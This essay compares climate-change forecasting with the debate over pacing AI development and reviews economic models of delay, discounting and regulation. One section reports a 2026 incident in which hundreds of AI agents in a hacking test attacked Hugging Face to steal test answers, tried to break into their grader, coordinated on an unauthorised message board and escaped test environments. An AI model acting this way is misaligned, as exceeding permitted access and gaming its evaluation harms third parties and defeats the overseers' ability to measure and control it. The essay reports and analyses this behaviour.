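Many officials treated uncertainty as a reason to feel safe. In 1980 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, reacted angrily to a draft government report on carbon dioxide, saying that it was a disservice to alarm the public over hazards "so speculative and uncertain". That spring a panel under the economist Thomas Schelling made the most thoughtful case for waiting: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

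This was also a forecast, and it was wrong. In 2013 the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity was still Charney's 1.5–4.5°C, and it narrowed substantially only in 2021. By then annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had nearly doubled. Uncertainty also means that the outcome could be worse than expected, as well as better. *Changing Climate* held that the temperature record made the lower part of the range more likely. Nierenberg and colleagues defend this as a fair reading of the data in 1983, which it may have been, but later research has all but ruled out the bottom of that range.

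The distance of the harm made delay easier to justify. The economist William Nordhaus, who wrote part of *Changing Climate*, expected carbon dioxide to double around 2070, and not around 2035 as a common earlier method implied. The oceanographer Roger Revelle's workshop concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely to disappear in less than 200 years. The committee took such findings to mean that governments had longer to decide. But the date when damage arrives is not the last date when action can prevent it, and the ocean delay described in 1979 meant that the two could be decades apart. (How much a distant harm should count against a present cost is a further question, which depends on the discount rate.)

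In fairness to the committee, no cheap replacement for fossil fuels existed in 1983, and it recommended research that could create one. It also suggested that greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide might be easier to control first. Governments acted to control CFCs four years later, though they did so to protect the ozone layer.

Industry began to fund doubt on a large scale only after these honest hesitations. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens would "understand" the uncertainties in climate science. In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's private and public statements. About 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged that warming was real and caused by humans, but only 12 per cent of the company's newspaper advertisements on the subject did so, and 81 per cent expressed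 doubt.

The campaign worked because it exaggerated real uncertainty. Scientists were unsure about clouds, oceans and regional effects, so a company could quote them accurately and still leave the false impression that they doubted the warming itself. The timing is also a warning for people who want to pace AI. Governments had put off action for years before anyone paid them to be sceptical, so exposing bad faith would not have been enough to make them act.

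### The cost of believing too much

Believing every warning to avoid repeating these mistakes would also be a mistake. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Some famous environmental forecasts also failed, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade.

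The best-known attempt to learn from such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. Its first volume (2001) tells the history of 14 hazards, including asbestos, overfishing and X-rays. In most of these cases, credible warnings came years or decades before governments acted, and the delay led to deaths and financial losses. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, for example, but Britain didn't ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999.

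Critics objected that the agency had chosen hazards that turned out to be real. Such histories can show how much harm delay does when a warning is right, but not how often warnings are right. The second volume (2013) tried to answer this objection with a chapter on false alarms, for which Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as needless scares. They found only four that were clearly false alarms leading to needless regulation: the swine flu vaccination, US restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, the regulation of irradiated food, and the response to a disease of American maize. Most of the others were real risks, remained undecided, or had never led to regulation.

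Four out of 88 is not the rate of false alarms among warnings, because the list contains only scares notable enough for someone to complain about. The definition also excludes warnings that regulators ignored and that came to nothing, since those led to no needless rule. Calculating the rate would require a list of all the credible warnings from some past year and their outcomes, which the agency did not compile. The chapter does, however, refute the claim that governments regulate imaginary dangers all the time.

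### When the warning comes from the seller

Oil companies forecast warming in private and cast doubt on it in public, whereas frontier AI companies publicly warn about the product they sell. Exxon's internal forecasts are persuasive because they ran against the company's interest and were not written to impress outsiders, neither of which is true of an AI chief executive's public essay.

Anthropic's warnings can be read as sincere because they have drawbacks for the company. Amodei writes that Anthropic has kept warning although people accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. A company that only wanted sales could leave out the risk of losing control of its models. Anthropic also told the public about security incidents involving its own models, which few firms would do to attract customers.

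In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but advises readers not to let him design the remedy. When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He thinks every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would impose on its rivals the tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture goes further, because it treats the alarm itself as a way to get such rules.

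Karpf's position is the more useful of the two because it separates the warning from the remedy. Amodei's models are no more or less dangerous if he profits from a rule, but his profiting would be a strong reason to have someone else write it. A company gains by saying that its technology will be immensely powerful, so that claim deserves some skepticism. Because the company gains much less by admitting that its own model misbehaved on a particular day, such an admission deserves more weight, especially when outsiders can check it.

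### The Hugging Face incident as a warning

The most important admission so far concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running a standard test of hacking ability on unreleased models when its agents, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the test.

Early accounts described one or two agents. The scale became clear on 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent research firms published their investigations. One of the firms, METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Forlini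 (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that even then OpenAI had not disclosed everything.

Amodei argues against dismissing the incident as a contained failure at a single company, even though nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He believes a more capable group with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

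The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, some at Anthropic, where agents had also escaped their test environments to cheat. METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, much as aviation authorities investigate accidents. The UN's new scientific panel on AI also issued a brief on the Hugging Face incident.

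The incident is strong evidence for researchers' long-standing prediction that a system trained to score well would do so in ways its developers never intended. Hundreds of agents did this at once against a real company. The incident is weaker evidence for warnings of catastrophe, because that depends on how abilities grow and whether safeguards keep up. The number of agents reported was also revised from one or two to 700, which shows how unreliable the first reports of an AI incident can be. Outsiders learned the details only because OpenAI let them investigate, whereas climate scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958 at an observatory that no oil company controlled.

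### How good the forecasts about AI have been

Amodei's fear depends on how fast AI will advance, and there are enough past forecasts of AI progress to check how accurate they were. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of predictions with the results. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

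Some of the misses were large:

- Todd himself expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September.
- Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April.
- In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

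Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

By early September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions about AI and marked four as wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's about how soon AI would write 90 per cent of code. This seems to contradict Todd, but five is a tiny sample, and the site records the most publicised claims, which tend to come from famous people and company heads. Todd also found company heads too optimistic. The two tallies are consistent if the most prominent forecasters expected progress somewhat too soon and nearly everyone else expected it too late.

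Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what company leaders say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to eighteen. If that holds for Amodei's fear about the internet, his 6 to 12 months become anything from six months to three years. This is a rough guide, because Todd derived the rule from predictions about what AI can do, and nobody has a comparable record for predictions of harm. The climate forecasts had the same limit, since researchers could check the temperatures long before they could check the damage. Todd's results therefore refute the objection that warnings about AI rest on exaggerated progress, but they don't show how dangerous the progress is.

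### Whether shocks produce policy

Many people expect governments to act on AI only after a disaster, and they often cite the ozone layer as an example. In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring, a loss no model had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later.

The ozone hole mattered less at first than this suggests. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the United States banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978 based on that theory. Governments had also signed a framework convention on the ozone layer two months before the British paper appeared. When they agreed in 1987 to halve the use of CFCs, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that negotiators had deliberately set the hole aside.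 Proof followed within months, and in 1990 governments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out. The discovery of the hole sped up and strengthened a policy that governments had already begun in response to an early warning.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that binding global rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. It examines how governments responded to three past crises.

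| Crisis | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in asset values lost | New international bank rules and a board to monitor financial stability |
| WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack | Over 200,000 computers infected in a day, about $8 billion lost | Stronger national cyber authorities, few international rules |
| COVID-19 | Over 7 million recorded deaths, perhaps 19–36 million in all | Mostly separate national responses |

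The deadliest crisis produced the least coordination, so the size of the harm cannot determine how much coordination follows. Wilkinson and colleagues name four conditions that help: people see the event as a shared crisis, somebody has accepted authority to respond, institutions exist to act through, and the main players want the same thing. The financial crisis met all four. It struck every large economy at once, through a mechanism experts understood, and central banks were already in place.

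Three cases are too few to prove this, and the study has the same weakness as *Late Lessons* because it chose crises that had become famous. The finding that existing institutions matter has support from other fields. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, recounts two incidents. In 1988, a student's self-copying program halted a tenth of the early internet. The US government had no agency watching for such an event and created the first computer emergency team afterwards. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced gene-edited babies although his profession broadly agreed that nobody should make them yet, and China outlawed the practice only later.

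By these standards, the Hugging Face incident was a weak trigger. It harmed one company slightly, people disagreed about what it meant, and no international body had authority over it. It helped change Amodei's mind and influenced the debate about pacing through his essay, but it did not persuade President Trump, who rejected a slowdown two months later. A larger incident might do more, but only if someone has already prepared the rules and institutions to apply them.

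A shock can also push policy the wrong way. In March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody, made nuclear power America's lowest energy priority. President Carter's plan that summer relied heavily on coal and synthetic fuels, while Charney's panel was examining how burning such fuels would affect the climate. Voters could see the reactor on television but not the carbon dioxide. A dramatic AI accident might likewise draw attention to the kind of system involved and away from a larger danger elsewhere.

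### Questions to put to a warning

Nobody can know in advance which warnings are true, but the climate record suggests some questions that separate better ones from worse.

- Has anyone without a stake tried to break the argument? Most of Charney's panel had done little earlier work on carbon dioxide, which is why the White House could trust its verdict. METR's investigation is the nearest equivalent for AI, but a critic whom Karpf quotes doubts that METR is independent of Anthropic.
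- If the warning is true, what should people be able to see by now? In 1979 the answer was nothing, because of the oceans. For AI agents it was misbehaviour in tests, and companies have found plenty.
- By what date could events prove it wrong? If no group of agents comes close to the abilities Amodei described by the autumn of 2029, even a generous reading of his forecast will have failed.
- Has this forecaster usually been early or late? A known bias can be corrected, as with company leaders' dates.
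- Does the private evidence match the public statement? For Exxon it did not, and it took decades and leaked documents to find out. Regulators could require AI companies to hand over internal risk assessments now.
- When is the last moment at which action would still help? For an AI model that could be the day its developer releases the weights, which may come well before any harm.
- What would each mistake cost, and who could reverse it? Needless saccharin labels were easy to remove. Carbon dioxide is not, and a needless delay to a medical discovery also costs lives that nobody can give back.

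## Deciding how much to slow down before the risk is understood

A government that believes a warning still has to decide how much to give up in response. Economists have studied this decision for climate change since the 1970s. Their answers depend mainly on how far away the harm is and on what people can learn and undo before it arrives.

### What a future loss is worth today

Economists compare costs in different years by means of a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they scale down a future amount to find its value today. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains the idea with a loan: at 3 per cent interest, £103 due next year is worth £100 now. For public decisions, many economists build the rate from a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

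discount rate = pure time preference + (aversion to inequality × growth)

Pure time preference is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. Aversion to inequality measures how quickly the good done by an extra pound falls as people get richer. If it is 1, a pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. People a century from now will probably be richer than people today, which is a reason to spend less on their behalf.

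In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set pure time preference at 0.1 per cent. He saw no ethical reason to value later generations less than the present one, so he allowed only for the chance of humanity dying out from an unrelated cause. According to a UK government note, the usual figure of 0.5 per cent did not suit a problem that moves wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. Stern added growth of 1.3 per cent, multiplied by an inequality aversion of 1, to reach a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and he concluded that sharp, immediate cuts in emissions were worthwhile.

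William Nordhaus, who had helped write the cautious American report of 1983, disagreed. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he argued that Stern's conclusions depended on a discount rate close to zero and would not hold at a more conventional one. His later work used a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent, an aversion to inequality of 2 and growth of about 2 per cent. Together these give a discount rate of about 5.5 per cent, close to what investors earn. At such rates the best policy is what he calls a climate-policy ramp, with modest cuts now and much steeper ones later, when societies are richer.

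Nordhaus illustrated what Stern's assumptions imply by imagining that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01 per cent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. Those assumptions would justify paying about $7 trillion today, or 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, to remove it. Nordhaus thought this absurd, and it is a good objection to a near-zero rate. But market returns don't settle the matter either, because they reflect how people trade their own present against their own future, and people who will be born in 2150 have no part in those trades.

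At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today. At 5.5 per cent, it is worth $4.7 billion. If each rate is equally likely to be right, the average value is about $127 billion, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1 per cent, well below the midpoint of 3.45 per cent. Doubt about the discount rate is therefore a reason to use a low one for distant harm. Experts seem to have settled on a similar rate. In a survey reported in *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), more than three-quarters of them found 2 per cent acceptable, though most did not use the simple Ramsey formula to choose a rate.

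If the same damage comes in ten years, it is worth $870 billion today at Stern's discount rate and $585 billion at Nordhaus's. The choice between these rates, which dominated debate in climate economics, changes the value by about half over ten years, compared with fiftyfold over a century. People who expect serious harm from AI within a decade should therefore argue less about the discount rate and more about how large and how likely the harm is.

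The one exception is harm that never ends. A fixed yearly loss that starts in ten years and lasts forever is worth nearly six times as much at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent as at 5.5 per cent. Human extinction would be a loss of this kind, so anyone who takes that risk seriously still has to decide how much future generations count.

### The value of finding out first

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that average costs and benefits are a poor guide when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't undo the decision if it later learns that the valley was worth more dry. If it leaves the valley alone for now, it can still build the dam later. The value of keeping that choice open is called option value, and governments that leave it out of their cost-benefit studies will approve too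 many dams.

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which seems to favour cutting emissions early. However, Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck pointed out that spending on cuts is also irreversible, which favours waiting. A country that scraps its coal plants and builds replacements cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. Kolstad's calculations in the 1990s suggested that this sunk investment mattered more, since a country that had emitted too much could make up for it by emitting less later. That is reasonable for gradual warming, but much less so if the damage comes suddenly at some threshold.

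Pacing AI requires less irrecoverable investment than rebuilding an energy system, because a company that slows its research can speed up again. But the company can permanently lose its lead over rivals, and patients may die waiting for a treatment that faster AI would have found.

A small example shows how the two kinds of mistake change the decision. Suppose AI development lasts two periods. Fast development brings benefits worth 10 in each period, and slow development brings 6. There is a 20 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and if it is, going fast in either period causes a single irreversible harm of 30. Slow development is safe.

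A society that goes fast in both periods gains 20 but has a 20 per cent chance of losing 30, so it ends up with 14 on average. Suppose instead that it goes slowly in the first period, gaining 6, and uses the time to find out whether AI is dangerous. In the second period it goes fast if AI is safe, which adds 10 with a probability of 80 per cent, and stays slow if not, which adds 6 with a probability of 20 per cent. Its average total is 6 + 8 + 1.2 = 15.2. If it learns nothing from the slow period, it does best to stay slow, and gets only 12.

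Now suppose that a dangerous AI does harm of 15 in each fast period, and that the harm stops once people notice it and slow down. If nobody slows down, the harm still adds up to 30. A society that starts fast gains 10 in the first period and expects to lose 3. By the second period it knows whether the AI is dangerous and gains 9.2 on average, for an expected total of 16.2.

| Policy | One harm of 30, irreversible | Harm of 15 a period, stoppable |
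|---|---|---|
| Start fast | 14 | 16.2 |
| Start slowly and learn | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Stay slow and learn nothing | 12 | 12 |

Slowing down is worthwhile when the extra time produces reliable knowledge and the harm cannot be undone. Suppose that research during the slow period can miss a danger, and that society speeds up whenever the research finds none. If the harm is irreversible, slowing down is then better than going fast only if the research has at least a 77 per cent chance of detecting a danger that exists. Few people would claim that today's tests of AI models are that reliable, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has warned that clear evidence may come too late.

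Climate policymakers misused this kind of reasoning. For Schelling's panel in 1980, waiting to learn more meant continuing to emit, which was the irreversible choice, and the learning took far longer than the panel expected. In AI, holding back is the choice that keeps options open, but those who favour it have to show that they will learn faster than Schelling's generation did.

### When the worst case outweighs everything else

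The example gave the harm a definite size, but in 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when nobody can say how bad the worst case is. If there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, a 1 in 40 chance of losing 40, and so on without end, each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the chances fell by a factor of four each time the loss doubled, the total would be only 2. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when the chances of extreme outcomes fall slowly.

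Weitzman argued that the climate has such a tail, because scientists infer its sensitivity from limited data and can't firmly rule out very high values. If people's welfare also drops without limit as their consumption approaches zero, the expected loss from emissions is unbounded, whatever the discount rate, a result he called the dismal theorem. He concluded that a cost-benefit study that leaves out the extremes may leave out most of what matters, not that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

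Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only with both the fat tail and the unlimited drop in welfare, and that neither is a fact about the world. People accept small risks of death every day, so they evidently do not value survival infinitely. By the same reasoning, society would also have to spend nearly everything it has on preventing asteroid strikes, and nearly everything again on engineered viruses, which is impossible. In Nordhaus's own model, catastrophe also happened only if governments never responded as the damage mounted.

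His first two points hold for AI too. The third is weaker, because governments might have months to correct an AI policy, whereas they have had decades to correct climate policy. But the case for caution about AI hardly depends on a fat tail. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 to 10 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of a very large finite loss justifies a good deal of caution on an ordinary expected-loss calculation. However, Weitzman's argument doesn't determine how much to slow down, and it can also apply to slowing down itself if advanced AI would help prevent some other catastrophe.

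### Where the knowledge comes from

Economists who have modelled AI under uncertainty disagree most about how society finds out whether it is dangerous.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should switch to AI. If a disaster happens, it damages the sectors that use AI, some of which cannot switch back. The planner learns about the risk only from the passage of time, as each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In the paper's example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

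Because reassurance about the risk comes slowly, the best pace of adoption is also slow. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best path takes about 40 years to bring AI to every sector if AI raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. Better AI calls for slower adoption because they assume that damage grows in proportion to what the technology can do. The abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* says that the result holds if damages are large and proportional to productivity.

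They also find that companies left to themselves adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using AI can correct this, but a single tax for the whole economy works properly only if the sectors that could do the most harm to society also stand to lose the most themselves. Otherwise, a government may do better to keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

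Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, traces the case for delay to the assumption that we learn about harms simply by waiting. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use AI. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 3. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But the planner then learns whether AI is harmful and continues only if it is not, which adds 0.6 on average before discounting, so AI is worth trying despite the expected loss in the first period.

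That holds if people can abandon AI after a bad result. If they can't, Gans finds that learning by doing makes an optimist more careful but can still lead a pessimist to adopt a little AI to learn about it. If people learn in the lab instead, nobody has a reason to adopt AI faster, and an optimist facing an irreversible choice should delay.

Both models are about adoption, so they fit schools, banks and social media better than a frontier laboratory. A slow rollout to customers does nothing to stop agents from escaping during a test, as at Hugging Face. Gans's distinction still applies, because researchers can find some faults of a new AI model in a sealed test, but its effects on elections or on how children learn appear only after release. A sensible policy could restrain the training of stronger models while letting people keep using the existing ones, so that society can learn from their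 use.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together and ask what rule a regulator should set for a company that knows more than the regulator does. The company also gains more than society if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in.

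The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose itself, given what it knows. The cap keeps a company from going faster. A company that chooses to go slower has either seen bad news or wants to keep its options open, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society then does at least as well as it would if the regulator were in charge. This adaptive speed limit is the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

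This model comes closest to a theoretical argument for pacing AI rather than pausing it. It supports a type of rule but doesn't specify a speed. The regulator has to measure how far the technology has advanced, which is harder for AI than for emissions, and the model leaves out rival countries. A tax is an alternative to a cap, and the choice between them depends on what regulators can observe.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

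Acemoglu and Lensman assume a planner who is indifferent to risk and values an extra dollar equally however rich people already are. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, drops that assumption and asks what chance of human extinction would be worth taking for economic growth.

In Jones's simplest case, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year it runs, but each year also carries some risk of extinction. Running AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is higher than the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. For an American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the ratio is 10, which is above six, so AI is worth running. If the risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5, and society should shut AI down at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but they show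 that an error of one percentage point can lead to the wrong policy.

How long society should run AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Ramsey's formula includes the same quantity, called aversion to inequality. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent. If this quantity is 1, society should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

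Jones also calculates the largest one-off chance of extinction that would be worth accepting, compared with ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year.

| Aversion to inequality | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already rich gain little from more. But if AI halved the death rate, people could reasonably accept a risk above 25 per cent, since they would be trading one chance of dying for another. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

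Jones acknowledges that his model does not let society delay AI until it is safer, which is the purpose of pacing. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to allow for such a delay. His original table of the best pauses came from faulty code. In the version he corrected in August 2025, pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes an extreme version of the medical argument, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years, or about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. For a person who only wants to live longer, launching it immediately would therefore be better than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone were above 97 per cent.

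Few people propose never building advanced AI, so Bostrom's results on delay are more useful. A simplified version of his calculation shows how they arise. If the people who could benefit have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 per cent of them die during each year of waiting. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, a relative gain of 10 per cent, which far outweighs the 2.5 per cent lost to deaths. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after nearly nine years, when the risk reaches 20 per cent, it no longer exceeds that loss.

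Bostrom finds that the best delay is shorter than ten years over most of the range he considers. The longest delays are justified when safety research progresses moderately slowly, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research makes it pointless. Discounting also has the opposite effect from the one it has in climate policy. A higher discount rate generally lengthens the best delay, because it reduces the value of extra life in distant centuries much more than it reduces the weight of near-term danger.

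These results count only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and someone who cares about them would wait much longer to remove even a small risk. Bostrom says in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyse that view but left it out for length, so the paper does not show which timing is best overall. This did not satisfy Haggstrom, who at 58 is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom wants to serve. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

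### What too much caution costs

The deaths from delay that Bostrom describes are hypothetical, but researchers have tried to count real deaths from slowing nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, many governments tightened their rules, cancelled planned reactors or closed working ones. Coal supplied much of the electricity those reactors would have produced, and coal smoke kills people every day without making the news.

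The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. In 2017 Peter Lang estimated that if reactors had kept spreading and getting cheaper as fast as they did before the slowdown of the late 1960s and 1970s, they could have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2015. That is more carbon dioxide than the world can still emit if it is to keep warming to 1.5°C. These figures are an upper limit on the harm from caution, because caution was only one of the reasons reactors became expensive, and nobody knows how long the early fall in costs would have lasted.

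Germany is a clearer case, because it closed reactors that were already running. The government shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power stations to estimate how the system would have run without the early closures. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by dirtier air. They concluded that a government would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to justify the policy.

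The German decision fails both tests from the two-period example. The earthquake and tsunami in Japan revealed little about German reactors, and the government did not use the following years to learn whether they were safe enough to keep. The government also compared nuclear power with a hypothetical safe alternative instead of coal, the actual alternative.

Anyone who wants to slow AI should therefore ask what people will use in its place. If they keep using existing models, they lose whatever better ones would have added, which could include medical treatments. If they turn to less careful developers, pacing could leave everyone worse off, as replacing nuclear power with coal did. The comparison is limited because by 2011 engineers had half a century of experience with reactors and a fair idea of how bad an accident could be. Nobody has that experience or knowledge of models that do not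 yet exist, so the German mistake is a better argument against keeping old restrictions without reexamining them than against adopting new ones.

### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks we should ask of any slowdown, "what would you do with the extra time?" His main answer is safety research, now that AI models are strong enough to learn from. In Gans's terms, researchers first had to learn by doing, which meant building stronger models, and can now learn a great deal in the laboratory. Amodei also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI. None of these economic models includes the benefit of that debate, which would remain even if the safety research failed.

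In Gan's model, how much to slow down depends on one unknown number, the productivity of safety research. A company divides its compute among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Each month of running a powerful model adds risk, and so does each step to a stronger one. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it makes a catastrophe more likely if the company learns nothing about safety in the meantime.

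Gan's main scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Gan then supposes that a company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original schedule a year late. Because compute doubles every six months, work that would have taken half the company's compute a year earlier now takes only an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research.

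This policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service, including all the value of the first two years. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no rule can both keep the monthly risk below Gan's ceiling and limit the delay to a year.

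Nobody has measured that productivity, and the starting risk of 75 per cent is far above most researchers' estimates, so the 8 per cent is an illustration and not a forecast. Gan's model is more convincing about how a company should use a pause. It assumes that a company learns something about safety just from watching its AI models in use. By his formula, a company that stops all its research for a year and uses its computers to serve customers removes about 40 per cent of the danger from any later model. If it spends that year doing safety research with the compute it was using to build stronger models, it removes about 89 per cent. A rule that limited only the speed of development would allow either pause.

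## Setting up a body to assess the science

How much to slow AI down depends on things few politicians can judge, such as whether a test would catch a dangerous model or whether another year of safety research would help. Governments that had the same difficulty with the climate set up the IPCC, and people who call for an "IPCC for AI" want a body with the same authority. In 2026, however, the IPCC came within weeks of losing permission to spend its own money. Governments make every IPCC decision by consensus, which gives the body its authority but also led to this crisis.

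### How an IPCC report is made

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, but hundreds of volunteer scientists write its reports. One working group assesses the physical science, a second assesses the effects of warming and how people can adapt, and a third assesses ways to cut emissions. A final volume combines their findings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) outlines the procedure.

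Work on a report begins with scoping, in which experts nominated by governments and observer organisations meet to draft an outline. Governments then approve the outline, so they decide what the report will cover before anyone writes it. Governments and observer organisations also nominate candidate authors, and the scientists who lead each working group choose among them for expertise and regional balance. In August 2025 they chose 664 people from 111 countries for the current assessment, the seventh.

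Other experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone review the last. The authors must answer the reviewers' comments in writing. Few scientific texts have been checked by as many people as the physical science volume of 2021, which had 234 authors, cited more than 14,000 papers and received about 78,000 comments.

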